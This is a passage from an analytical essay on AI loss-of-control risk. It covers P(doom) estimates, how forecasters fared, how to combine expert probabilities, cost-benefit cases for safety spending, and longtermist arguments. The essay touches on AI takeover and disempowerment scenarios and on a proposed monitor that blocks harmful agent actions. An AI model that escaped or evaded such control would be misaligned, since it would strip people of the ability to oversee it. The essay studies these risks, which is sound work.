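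which gives P = 1%. A government that compares expected costs and rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were below 1%, whether or not any official ever mentions a figure. The implied figure depends on the other assumptions, of course. The government may simply doubt that the measure would work.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that even a perfectly accurate P(doom) wouldn't show how much a given law would change the risk, which is what a policymaker needs to know. For asteroids, the obvious baseline is what happens if nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no obvious baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people want.

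Masrani argues in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that people can make decisions without probabilities, by proposing actions, criticising them, and choosing whichever survives the criticism best. In practice, someone will soon object that a measure is too burdensome for such a remote danger, which brings likelihood back into the discussion, though perhaps only as a rough comparison. Some formal decision rules also use no probabilities.

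Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. Alexander mainly argues that numbers are clearer than words such as "unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the extra precision is false when the number comes from a vague fear, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

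A single number also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Most people would give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and the same for a coin they know is biased in an unknown direction. Alexander sees no problem with this, since anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants policymakers to ask routinely how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, with whatever remains counted as ignorance.

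In Lohn's notation, one expert might report 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, and another 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence, so both experts arrive at 25%, although one claims to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing. Oddly, the formula would also give a probability of 100% if there were slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. Lohn's two questions are useful even without the formula, but he concedes that the answers would still be attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

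### How past forecasts have turned out

When the organisers checked in 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes large errors about AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

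The participants didn't underestimate technology in general. Both groups expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change would be right about loss of control every year until it happened, so its good record is little reassurance about that risk.

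The institute also compared people's accuracy on near-term questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100, and found almost no correlation. This is a weak test, since only some of the 38 questions were about AI. The superforecasters' low expectations of AI progress may still suggest that their risk estimates were too low. But by their own reckoning the correction would be modest, since assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 raised their median estimate of the risk of extinction only to 1%.

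Pessimists also have a track record of predictions. The research group Epoch AI analysed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Three quarters of them had given more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
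| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents predicted benchmark results fairly well but were less accurate about other developments. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. Their errors about real-world effects matter more here than their success on benchmarks, because loss of control depends on how AI behaves in the world and how people respond. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected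 it later.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. Experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Developments the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

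The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. These scores are a good reason to distrust anyone who was confident that AI would advance slowly, but none of them tests a prediction about whether people can control more capable systems.

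### Why a very low estimate is also hard to defend

If nobody can justify 5%, it may seem prudent to treat the risk as practically zero. But a very low probability is a strong claim, and needs an extremely reliable argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

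P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. This is ten thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake may be in the calculations, the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a hard science and knew how much was at stake. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15,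 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

A closer parallel comes from particle physics, where critics feared that colliders could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the chance of one such disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had around 30 steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than the estimated risk.

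The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety analysis. It had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so a reassuring conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is flawed. For the later Large Hadron Collider, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance that such a figure is wrong is far greater than the figure itself.

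A flaw in the reasoning behind a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as higher, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe should also become less sure. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

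The formula rules out some of the lowest estimates of AI risk unless they can be defended much more fully. The lowest estimate among the sceptics who debated AI risk in 2023 was one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the sceptical arguments contain a serious flaw, then for that estimate to hold, the risk would have to be below one in 100,000 even if they are flawed, which few people could justify. An estimate of 1% is far less sensitive to such a flaw. With the same 10% chance of a flaw, and a 5% risk if there is one, it rises only to 1.4%.

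The risk if the argument fails is still a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate is overconfident than for producing a replacement.

Several independent arguments can support a lower probability of disaster than one argument can. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays long ago and survived. If they were stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The survival stories about AI have a similar structure, but they are less independent, because if alignment turns out to be harder than expected, oversight probably will too.

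### Combining different estimates

If three experts give estimates of 0.1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 18.4%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each estimate to odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three odds are about 0.001, 0.053 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.037, which converts back to a probability of 3.6%. The table also shows the effect of lowering the smallest estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion.

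| Method | 0.1%, 5% and 50% | One in a billion, 5% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 18.4% | 18.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 0.04% |

The mean is the right estimate for someone who believes that one of the three experts has the correct probability but has no idea which. It follows from the same rule of probability as the formula for flawed arguments. Its weakness is that the highest estimate dominates, since more than 16 of the 18.4 percentage points come from the expert who said 50%.

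The geometric mean of odds suits experts who interpret the same evidence differently. Lohn recommends a version of it, logarithmic pooling, for that situation. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery multiplies every expert's odds by ten, the combined odds also rise tenfold, which isn't true of the mean of their probabilities. But one extremely low estimate can lower the result a hundredfold, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero.

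The median is the safest summary of the forecasts when some answers may be careless or insincere, because no single extreme answer can move it far. In the 2022 tournament, medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasters on the near-term questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this advantage carries over to existential risk, where most forecasters may share the same biases, which taking the median would not correct.

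The choice matters even when one person does the estimating. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argued that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. Even if that is right, the probability that matters for a decision can be much higher. For example, if there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 40%, the risk is probably 1%, but the overall probability of catastrophe, which is the figure needed to calculate an expected loss, is 8.8%.

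When experts' estimates are combined, the overlap in their evidence can affect the result more than the type of average used. Lohn gives the example of two experts who put the risk of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have read the same articles, logarithmic pooling gives about 17%. If each has separate evidence and neither admits to any ignorance, a standard rule for combining independent evidence gives 4%, because each has a separate reason to think catastrophe unlikely.

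The 4% figure is based on the assumption that both experts started from even odds. If they had started from 1%, each would have found evidence that raised their estimate of the risk, and the same two numbers would combine to about 81%. Most people who estimate AI risk draw on the same arguments and incidents, so it is hard to justify treating their estimates as independent, whether doing so makes the combined figure lower or higher.

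### Whether disagreement should make people less certain

Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% learns that someone equally well informed puts it at 50%. If the sceptic allows a 10% chance that the other person is right, the sceptic's estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. A pessimist at 50% who makes the same allowance for the sceptic drops only to about 45%. The same allowance therefore raises the sceptic's estimate about fiftyfold but lowers the pessimist's by a tenth.

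Sceptics can fairly object that if disagreement always counted, anyone could raise everyone else's estimate by naming a high number. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether readers would believe them if they gave an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers shouldn't, because a number given without reasons deserves little weight. Disagreement should count only when the other person has seen the same evidence, has thought about it as carefully, and has no obvious bias that would explain the difference.

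The stalemate that Karger and colleagues found in the 2022 tournament came close to meeting the first two conditions. But the superforecasters could suspect the specialists of bias because of their choice of field, and the specialists could suspect the superforecasters because they had earned their reputation on questions where dramatic change is rare. Such suspicions justify giving the other side less than equal weight, but hardly justify ignoring it, particularly for a sceptic. A sceptic's estimate of 0.1% would rise tenfold if they conceded even a 2% chance that the person who said 50% is right.

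## The case for attention from expected loss to people alive today

A sceptic who settles on a probability of 0.1% or 1% still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, think it can be, because an unlikely event with very severe consequences can be just as worrying as a likely one with milder consequences. The argument doesn't need to count anyone who is not yet born. In its plainest version it has three premises:

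1. Loss of control over AI would do extreme harm.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. People can do something to lower that probability.

The conclusion is that the problem deserves resources. Severity appears only in the first premise, and it can't support the conclusion without the other two, because the benefit of a safety measure is a product:

Benefit = harm × probability × share of the risk removed

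The benefit is zero if any of the three factors is zero. A nearby exploding star might do as much harm as loss of control over AI, but nobody proposes spending money to prevent one, because no amount would help. Severity counts no more than the other two factors, so a harm ten times as great justifies no extra spending if it is also ten times less likely.

Bengio and colleagues rely on the second premise as well as the first. They describe the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown, and a few sentences later as non-negligible, citing surveys of AI researchers. Only the second description supports a calculation of expected loss. Someone who accepts only that the likelihood is unknown needs an argument based on precaution instead.

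The premises also leave the amount open. "Resources" could mean twenty salaries or a tenth of the economy, and the difference depends on numbers.

### What a small cut in the risk is worth

Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when deciding whether a road-safety rule is worth its cost. If workers will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in return for $1,000, the value of a statistical life is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

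If each of 340 million Americans has a 1% risk of dying because of loss of control over AI, the expected number of deaths is 3.4 million. A programme that cut the risk by one hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, would save 34,000 expected lives, worth $340 billion at $10 million per life. The table repeats the calculation for lower starting risks.

| Starting risk | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a hundredth | Value |
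|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4 million | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.1% | 340,000 | 3,400 | $34 billion |
| 0.01% | 34,000 | 340 | $3.4 billion |
| 0.001% | 3,400 | 34 | $340 million |

The $340 million in the last row would still fund a substantial research programme. It would not come close to justifying a halt to the industry, since it equals about four days' combined revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the rate they had reached by the end of 2025.

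Some sceptics' own estimates are high enough to matter here. The median sceptic in the 2023 debate over AI risk gave existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance by 2100, which is close to the second row. But few of today's adults would still be alive if the catastrophe came in 2090. Agencies also discount later benefits. At 7% a year, the highest rate that Shulman and Thornley consider, a life saved in 50 years counts for about a thirtieth of a life saved now. A sceptic who thinks the danger lies mostly in the second half of the century would therefore get a much smaller figure from the same 0.12%.

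The value of a statistical life also has limits as a measure of catastrophe. It is estimated from small risks that people run separately, and it gives odd results when the risk is large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than average income. It also gives a 10% chance that everyone dies the same weight as the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think the first is worse. Like any count of deaths, it leaves out permanent disempowerment. The last two limits suggest that the table understates the harm from loss of control.

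### Working backwards from what governments spend

Richard Posner, a US federal judge and legal scholar, applied this kind of reasoning to extreme risks in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He concentrated on asteroids, an accident in a particle collider, climate change and bioterrorism, and set aside superintelligent machines, which he thought were decades away.

In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) applies his basic rule to a less extreme case, a hypothetical tsunami like the one in the Indian Ocean that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. By this rule, a government should compare that yearly average with the yearly cost of protection. Warning systems and public education would probably be worth their cost, but moving people away from the coast usually would not, even though it would save more lives.

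Posner also runs the calculation in reverse, a method he calls inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divides the yearly spending on a risk by the loss it would cause to get the probability at which that spending would be about right. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reviews this method. About $4 million a year was being spent on asteroid detection. An asteroid two kilometres wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million per life, so the spending implied a yearly probability of about one in 750 million. The estimated probability was one in 250,000, three thousand times as high, and Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

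Posner's figures implied that spending on asteroids large enough to kill everyone was already about right. But he got this result by cutting the value of a life from $2 million to $50,000 whenever the probability was below one in a million. Parson finds none of his reasons for the cut persuasive. If Posner had kept the $2 million figure, the largest asteroids would also have justified more spending.

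Parson's more serious objection is that the method compares total spending with the total loss, when what matters is how much the next dollar would achieve. If raising spending by 1% always lowers the probability by *a*%, the best amount to spend is

Spending = *a* × probability × loss

Multiplying an expected loss of $1 billion a year by *a* gives $1 billion if *a* is 1, $10 million if *a* is 0.01, and nothing if no available measure works. Posner did not estimate *a* for any of his four risks. An argument about AI that stops after multiplying severity by probability also lacks an estimate of *a*.

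### How much economists think society should spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones does include this factor. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the analogy is loose, since nobody showed that 4% was the right amount.

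His formula has the same structure as Parson's:

Spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the same as *a*, and Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of a life at 180 times a year's consumption, or about $10 million. Multiplying 0.01 by the 1% risk and by 180 gives 1.8% of GDP.

The full model assumes a 1% risk of extinction at a single point in time, after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The model gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the optimal spending in the model.

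| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of them and zero in the other third, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

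These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Yet Jones calculates that eliminating the removable half of the risk, a larger benefit, is worth only about 60% of one year's GDP. The model seems to use ten years of spending to calculate the effect on the risk, but only one year to calculate the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

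That correction removes the support for 15.8%, but not for spending in general. Spread over ten years, the simpler formula's 1.8% still gives 0.18% of GDP a year, or around $50 billion for the United States. The two answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the first few billion dollars achieve, which Jones did not measure. The simple formula assumes that they achieve a lot, while the full model assumes that they achieve hardly more per dollar than later billions.

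Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. From published estimates, they put the chance that one of these catastrophes kills at least five billion people in the next decade at about 1.85%. That gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

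They then assume that the package would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit cautiously:

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population.
- Among 330 million people, this saves 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
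- Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces that to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. The package therefore passes the test without counting benefits to future generations or foreigners, or the smaller disasters it might also prevent. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

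The argument is weaker for AI than for the package as a whole. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1 points comes from that spending. They also start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of *existential* catastrophe from AI within a century. They treat all of it as a chance that five billion people die, including any part that comes from disempowerment.

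However, the AI part would not have to reduce the risk by much. On the same assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. In Jones's model, $10 billion would achieve less than a tenth of that. For the whole $400 billion package, Shulman and Thornley assume about twenty times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones does. Both estimates use nearly the same severity, so whether a $10 billion programme is worth its cost depends on which guess about risk reduction is closer to the truth.

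A package of projects can also be worth less than the total of their separate values. An American Economic Association research summary explains that once society has removed one major threat, it should be somewhat less willing to pay to remove the next.

### Why research faces a lower bar than restriction

Restricting AI has a financial cost and also delays whatever good the technology would do. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs AI's benefits against its risks. In one version of the model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The risk worth accepting depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, a risk of up to 35% is acceptable. Under two assumptions that Jones finds more plausible, the limit is 4.9% or 1.9%.

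The limit rises sharply if AI also saves lives. If it halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the 4.9% limit rises to 29% and the 1.9% limit to 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they weigh directly against the risk of death.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a much lower acceptable risk than Jones does. In their main example, AI raises growth to 30% a year, yet the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is only 0.28%. Much of the difference comes from the value each places on life. Jones sets a year of life at six times a year's consumption, to match what people pay to avoid small risks. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a ratio of more than 400, which is far higher than people's behaviour supports.

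If AI would halve the death rate at once, as Jones assumes, a delay has to reduce risk far more than a research programme does to be worthwhile for people alive today. A one-year delay would lower each person's chance of survival by half a percentage point, so it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than one in 200 to save more lives than it loses. A research programme costing $340 million breaks even if it lowers each American's risk by one in ten million, a reduction 50,000 times smaller. For someone who puts the total risk at 0.001%, even a delay that removed all of it would lose more lives than it saved.

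Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. Counting only existing people, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion depends on AI greatly extending lives, which is uncertain. But anyone who argues from expected loss to people alive today has to count the lives AI might save as well as those it might end. The argument therefore supports research much better than it supports a ban.

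Posner's collider example shows how easily a case for restriction can fail when it depends on a tiny probability. The only evident way to remove the risk was to give up the experiments. Posner valued their benefits at $250 million a year, put the yearly chance of destroying the Earth at one in ten million, and calculated an overall net loss of $100 million. If the chance is instead one in 500 million, the limit suggested by European physicists, the expected cost of the risk falls from $500 million to $10 million and the collider is worth running. A modest study to find out which probability was right would have made sense in either case.

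Safety research is also easier to reverse than a restriction on AI. If a safety programme turns out to be useless, the government can close it and lose only what it has spent. It can lift a restriction too, but that won't bring back people who died waiting for a treatment. Loss of control may also be permanent, however, which can favour restriction. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay using a dangerous AI for as long as safety work is still lowering the risk.

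Research can also improve later decisions even if it makes no AI system safer. In an invented case, restricting AI would cost $400 billion, and there is a 10% chance that advanced systems will be hard to control. Going ahead without the restriction brings an expected loss of $2 trillion if they are hard to control and none if they are not. With no further evidence, the expected loss from going ahead is $200 billion. That is less than the cost of the restriction, so the government goes ahead.

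Now suppose that researchers can find out in advance whether the systems will be hard to control. The government would restrict AI only in the 10% of cases where the systems are hard to control, at an expected cost of $40 billion. The research is then worth $160 billion, the difference between $200 billion and $40 billion, though less reliable research would be worth less.

| How often the research is right | Chance that systems are hard to control, after a warning | What the government does after a warning | Value of the research |
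|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | Restricts AI | $160 billion |
| 80% of the time | 31% | Restricts AI | $56 billion |
| 60% of the time | 14% | Goes ahead | Nothing |

Restriction is worthwhile only if the chance of trouble is above 20%, since $400 billion is a fifth of $2 trillion. Research that is right 60% of the time can't raise the estimated chance that far, so it can't change the decision and has no value as information. This is a real concern for AI, because the two sides in the 2023 debate expected even their most informative near-term questions to shift their estimates only slightly. This argument gives no reason to pay for a study that won't change anyone's views, even if it may be good science.

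Neglect is the remaining reason for a lower bar. The first people to work on a problem can take the most promising questions, so early money usually achieves more than later money. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation as a promising step. That is about a seventeenth of the spending that would be justified at a starting risk of 0.001% in the table, if the money could cut the risk by a hundredth. But one grant scheme is a poor guide to total spending, because AI companies also pay for work on control. Researchers also sometimes neglect a problem because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

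### Whether spending lowers the risk at all

The third premise has the least evidence behind it. Jones assumes a value for effectiveness and tests how much the answer depends on it. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds that resemble ours in everything we know and differ in what we don't, and claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment only restates their judgement more vividly.

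The risk specialists surveyed in late 2025 were more optimistic, expecting cost-effective measures to nearly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030. If they were even roughly right, the third premise would hold. But people who work on reducing a risk have a motive to believe their work can succeed.

The only direct evidence is about how particular AI systems behave, such as the improved test results of Anthropic's models in 2026. Those results show that developers can change how a model behaves in tests, but not how much the change lowers the chance of losing control.

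No study could measure that effect directly. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package would break even by preventing one catastrophe in 65,000 decades like this one, and we can observe only one such decade. The case for a research project therefore has to rest on a plausible mechanism. Bengio and colleagues propose one in some detail: a "Scientist AI" trained to explain the world and estimate probabilities rather than to pursue goals. One use would be to estimate the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

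Such a system could prevent a loss of control, but only if developers installed it, and a company in a hurry might leave it out. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and reporting back what happened. Preventing a loss of control would then depend partly on legal and security measures, whose success is no easier to predict.

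Safety work could raise the risk if, as Cappelen and colleagues expect, developers use any safety margin to build more powerful systems. A method that makes AI agents more reliable also makes them more useful, so companies may hand them more decisions sooner.

This possibility weakens the argument more than a small effect would. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of cutting a 1% risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected value to Americans falls from $340 billion to $68 billion. If the chances are even, the value is zero, and if harm is more likely than benefit, greater severity makes the programme worse. A funder who accepts the first two premises must therefore still choose between projects. Work on detecting dangerous behaviour is less likely to raise the risk than work that also makes AI agents more capable, though a reassuring test result can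 encourage deployment too.

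## The case from future generations, and the problem of very small probabilities

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. The survivors of the first war could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, perhaps another billion years, and the second war would prevent all of those lives. Counting only the people killed gives the opposite ranking, since in a world of eight billion the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more.

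The calculations for people alive today left these descendants out. Including them makes extinction outweigh every other outcome. In the earlier example, extinction accounted for more than four fifths of Expert A's expected loss. If extinction also prevented a hundred billion future lives, its share would be nearly 99%.

### Bostrom's calculation and Ord's version

Nick Bostrom put a number on Parfit's comparison in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and that each lives for a hundred years. The number of future lives is then

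1 billion × 1 billion ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶

or ten million billion. Lowering the chance of extinction by "one millionth of one percentage point", which is 10⁻⁸, would save 10⁸ expected lives. In expectation, that is as good as saving 100 million people for certain.

Bostrom's less cautious estimate is that the future could hold 10⁵² lives or more if minds can run on computers and spread through the reachable universe. Even if that number has only a 1% chance of being right, he argues, reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. In the forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader tried to reproduce this result. Bostrom's inputs give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he states. The error doesn't change his conclusion, which is a sign of how little the argument depends on getting the numbers right.

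Bostrom concludes that people acting out of impartial concern for humanity should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. But Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the long-run future rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also appeals to a vast future, but relies less on tiny reductions in risk. Bostrom's calculation is meant to work even if the risk is small, whereas Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with AI as the largest source, and likens it to Russian roulette. He describes humanity as still in its infancy, with more power than wisdom, and thinks the danger could pass if humanity matures.

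### The ethical premises

Both versions depend on three premises:

1. A life counts equally whether someone lives it now or in a million years.
2. Value adds up, so that two good lives are worth twice as much as one, and bringing a good life into existence is as valuable as preserving one.
3. Extinction prevents all the good lives that would otherwise follow.

Economists routinely reject the first premise when they discount the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a life today. Many philosophers reply that a life doesn't matter less just because it comes later, although uncertainty about whether future people will exist is a good reason to discount.

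The second premise is more controversial. Some philosophers hold that making existing people happier is good, but that creating additional happy people is neutral. On their view, the second of Parfit's wars is worse than the first mainly because it kills 80 million more people. People can still regret the end of art, science and every family line, but that regret doesn't grow with the number of people who will never be born.

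The third premise is less secure for AI than for an asteroid, because AI systems could survive the people who lost control of them. Bostrom defines "humanity" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth. By that definition, a world run by AI systems after human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if those systems had what makes human life valuable. When he discusses whether another species might replace humans, he warns that nothing guarantees the replacement would have those qualities. Almost all the lives in his largest estimate are minds running on computers, so anyone who uses that estimate to argue for preventing loss of control has to explain why the AI systems that took over would not be such minds, or create them. One possible answer is that the systems might have no experiences.

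### Why a high risk makes the future worth less

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts all three premises but disputes the conclusion. He uses a model from Ord in which each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*.

If a century of human life has value *v* and humanity faces a risk *r* of extinction in each century, then surviving this century is worth *v* for this century, plus an expected *v*(1 − *r*) for the next, *v*(1 − *r*)² for the one after, and so on. This series adds up to *v*/*r*. Surviving this century is therefore worth five centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and a thousand if it is 0.1%.

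Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, so the gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, halving it for this century alone has the same expected value whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk also shortens the future that would be saved. At a risk of 20% per century, halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future that lasts five centuries on average. At 2%, it adds one point to the chance of a future that lasts fifty. Either way, the expected gain is half a century of human life.

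Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*, though that is still a lot by ordinary standards. If ten billion people live in each century, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth saves 100 million expected lives. But if the population is one billion, as Bostrom assumes, and the risk is 20% per century, his reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves only 50 expected lives, rather than the 100 million he calculated.

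Pessimism weakens the case for the programme more if the programme lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A one-point reduction is then worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 2%, but only 0.05*v* if it is 20%. Thorstad suggests that many people in this debate have been arguing their opponents' case, since pessimists stress that the risk is high and sceptics that it is low.

His result doesn't weaken the argument from people alive today. The gain of *fv* has two parts, *frv* for the present century and *f*(1 − *r*)*v* for all later ones. As the risk *r* rises, more of the gain comes from the present century, so a pessimist has a stronger argument from present lives and a weaker one from the far future.

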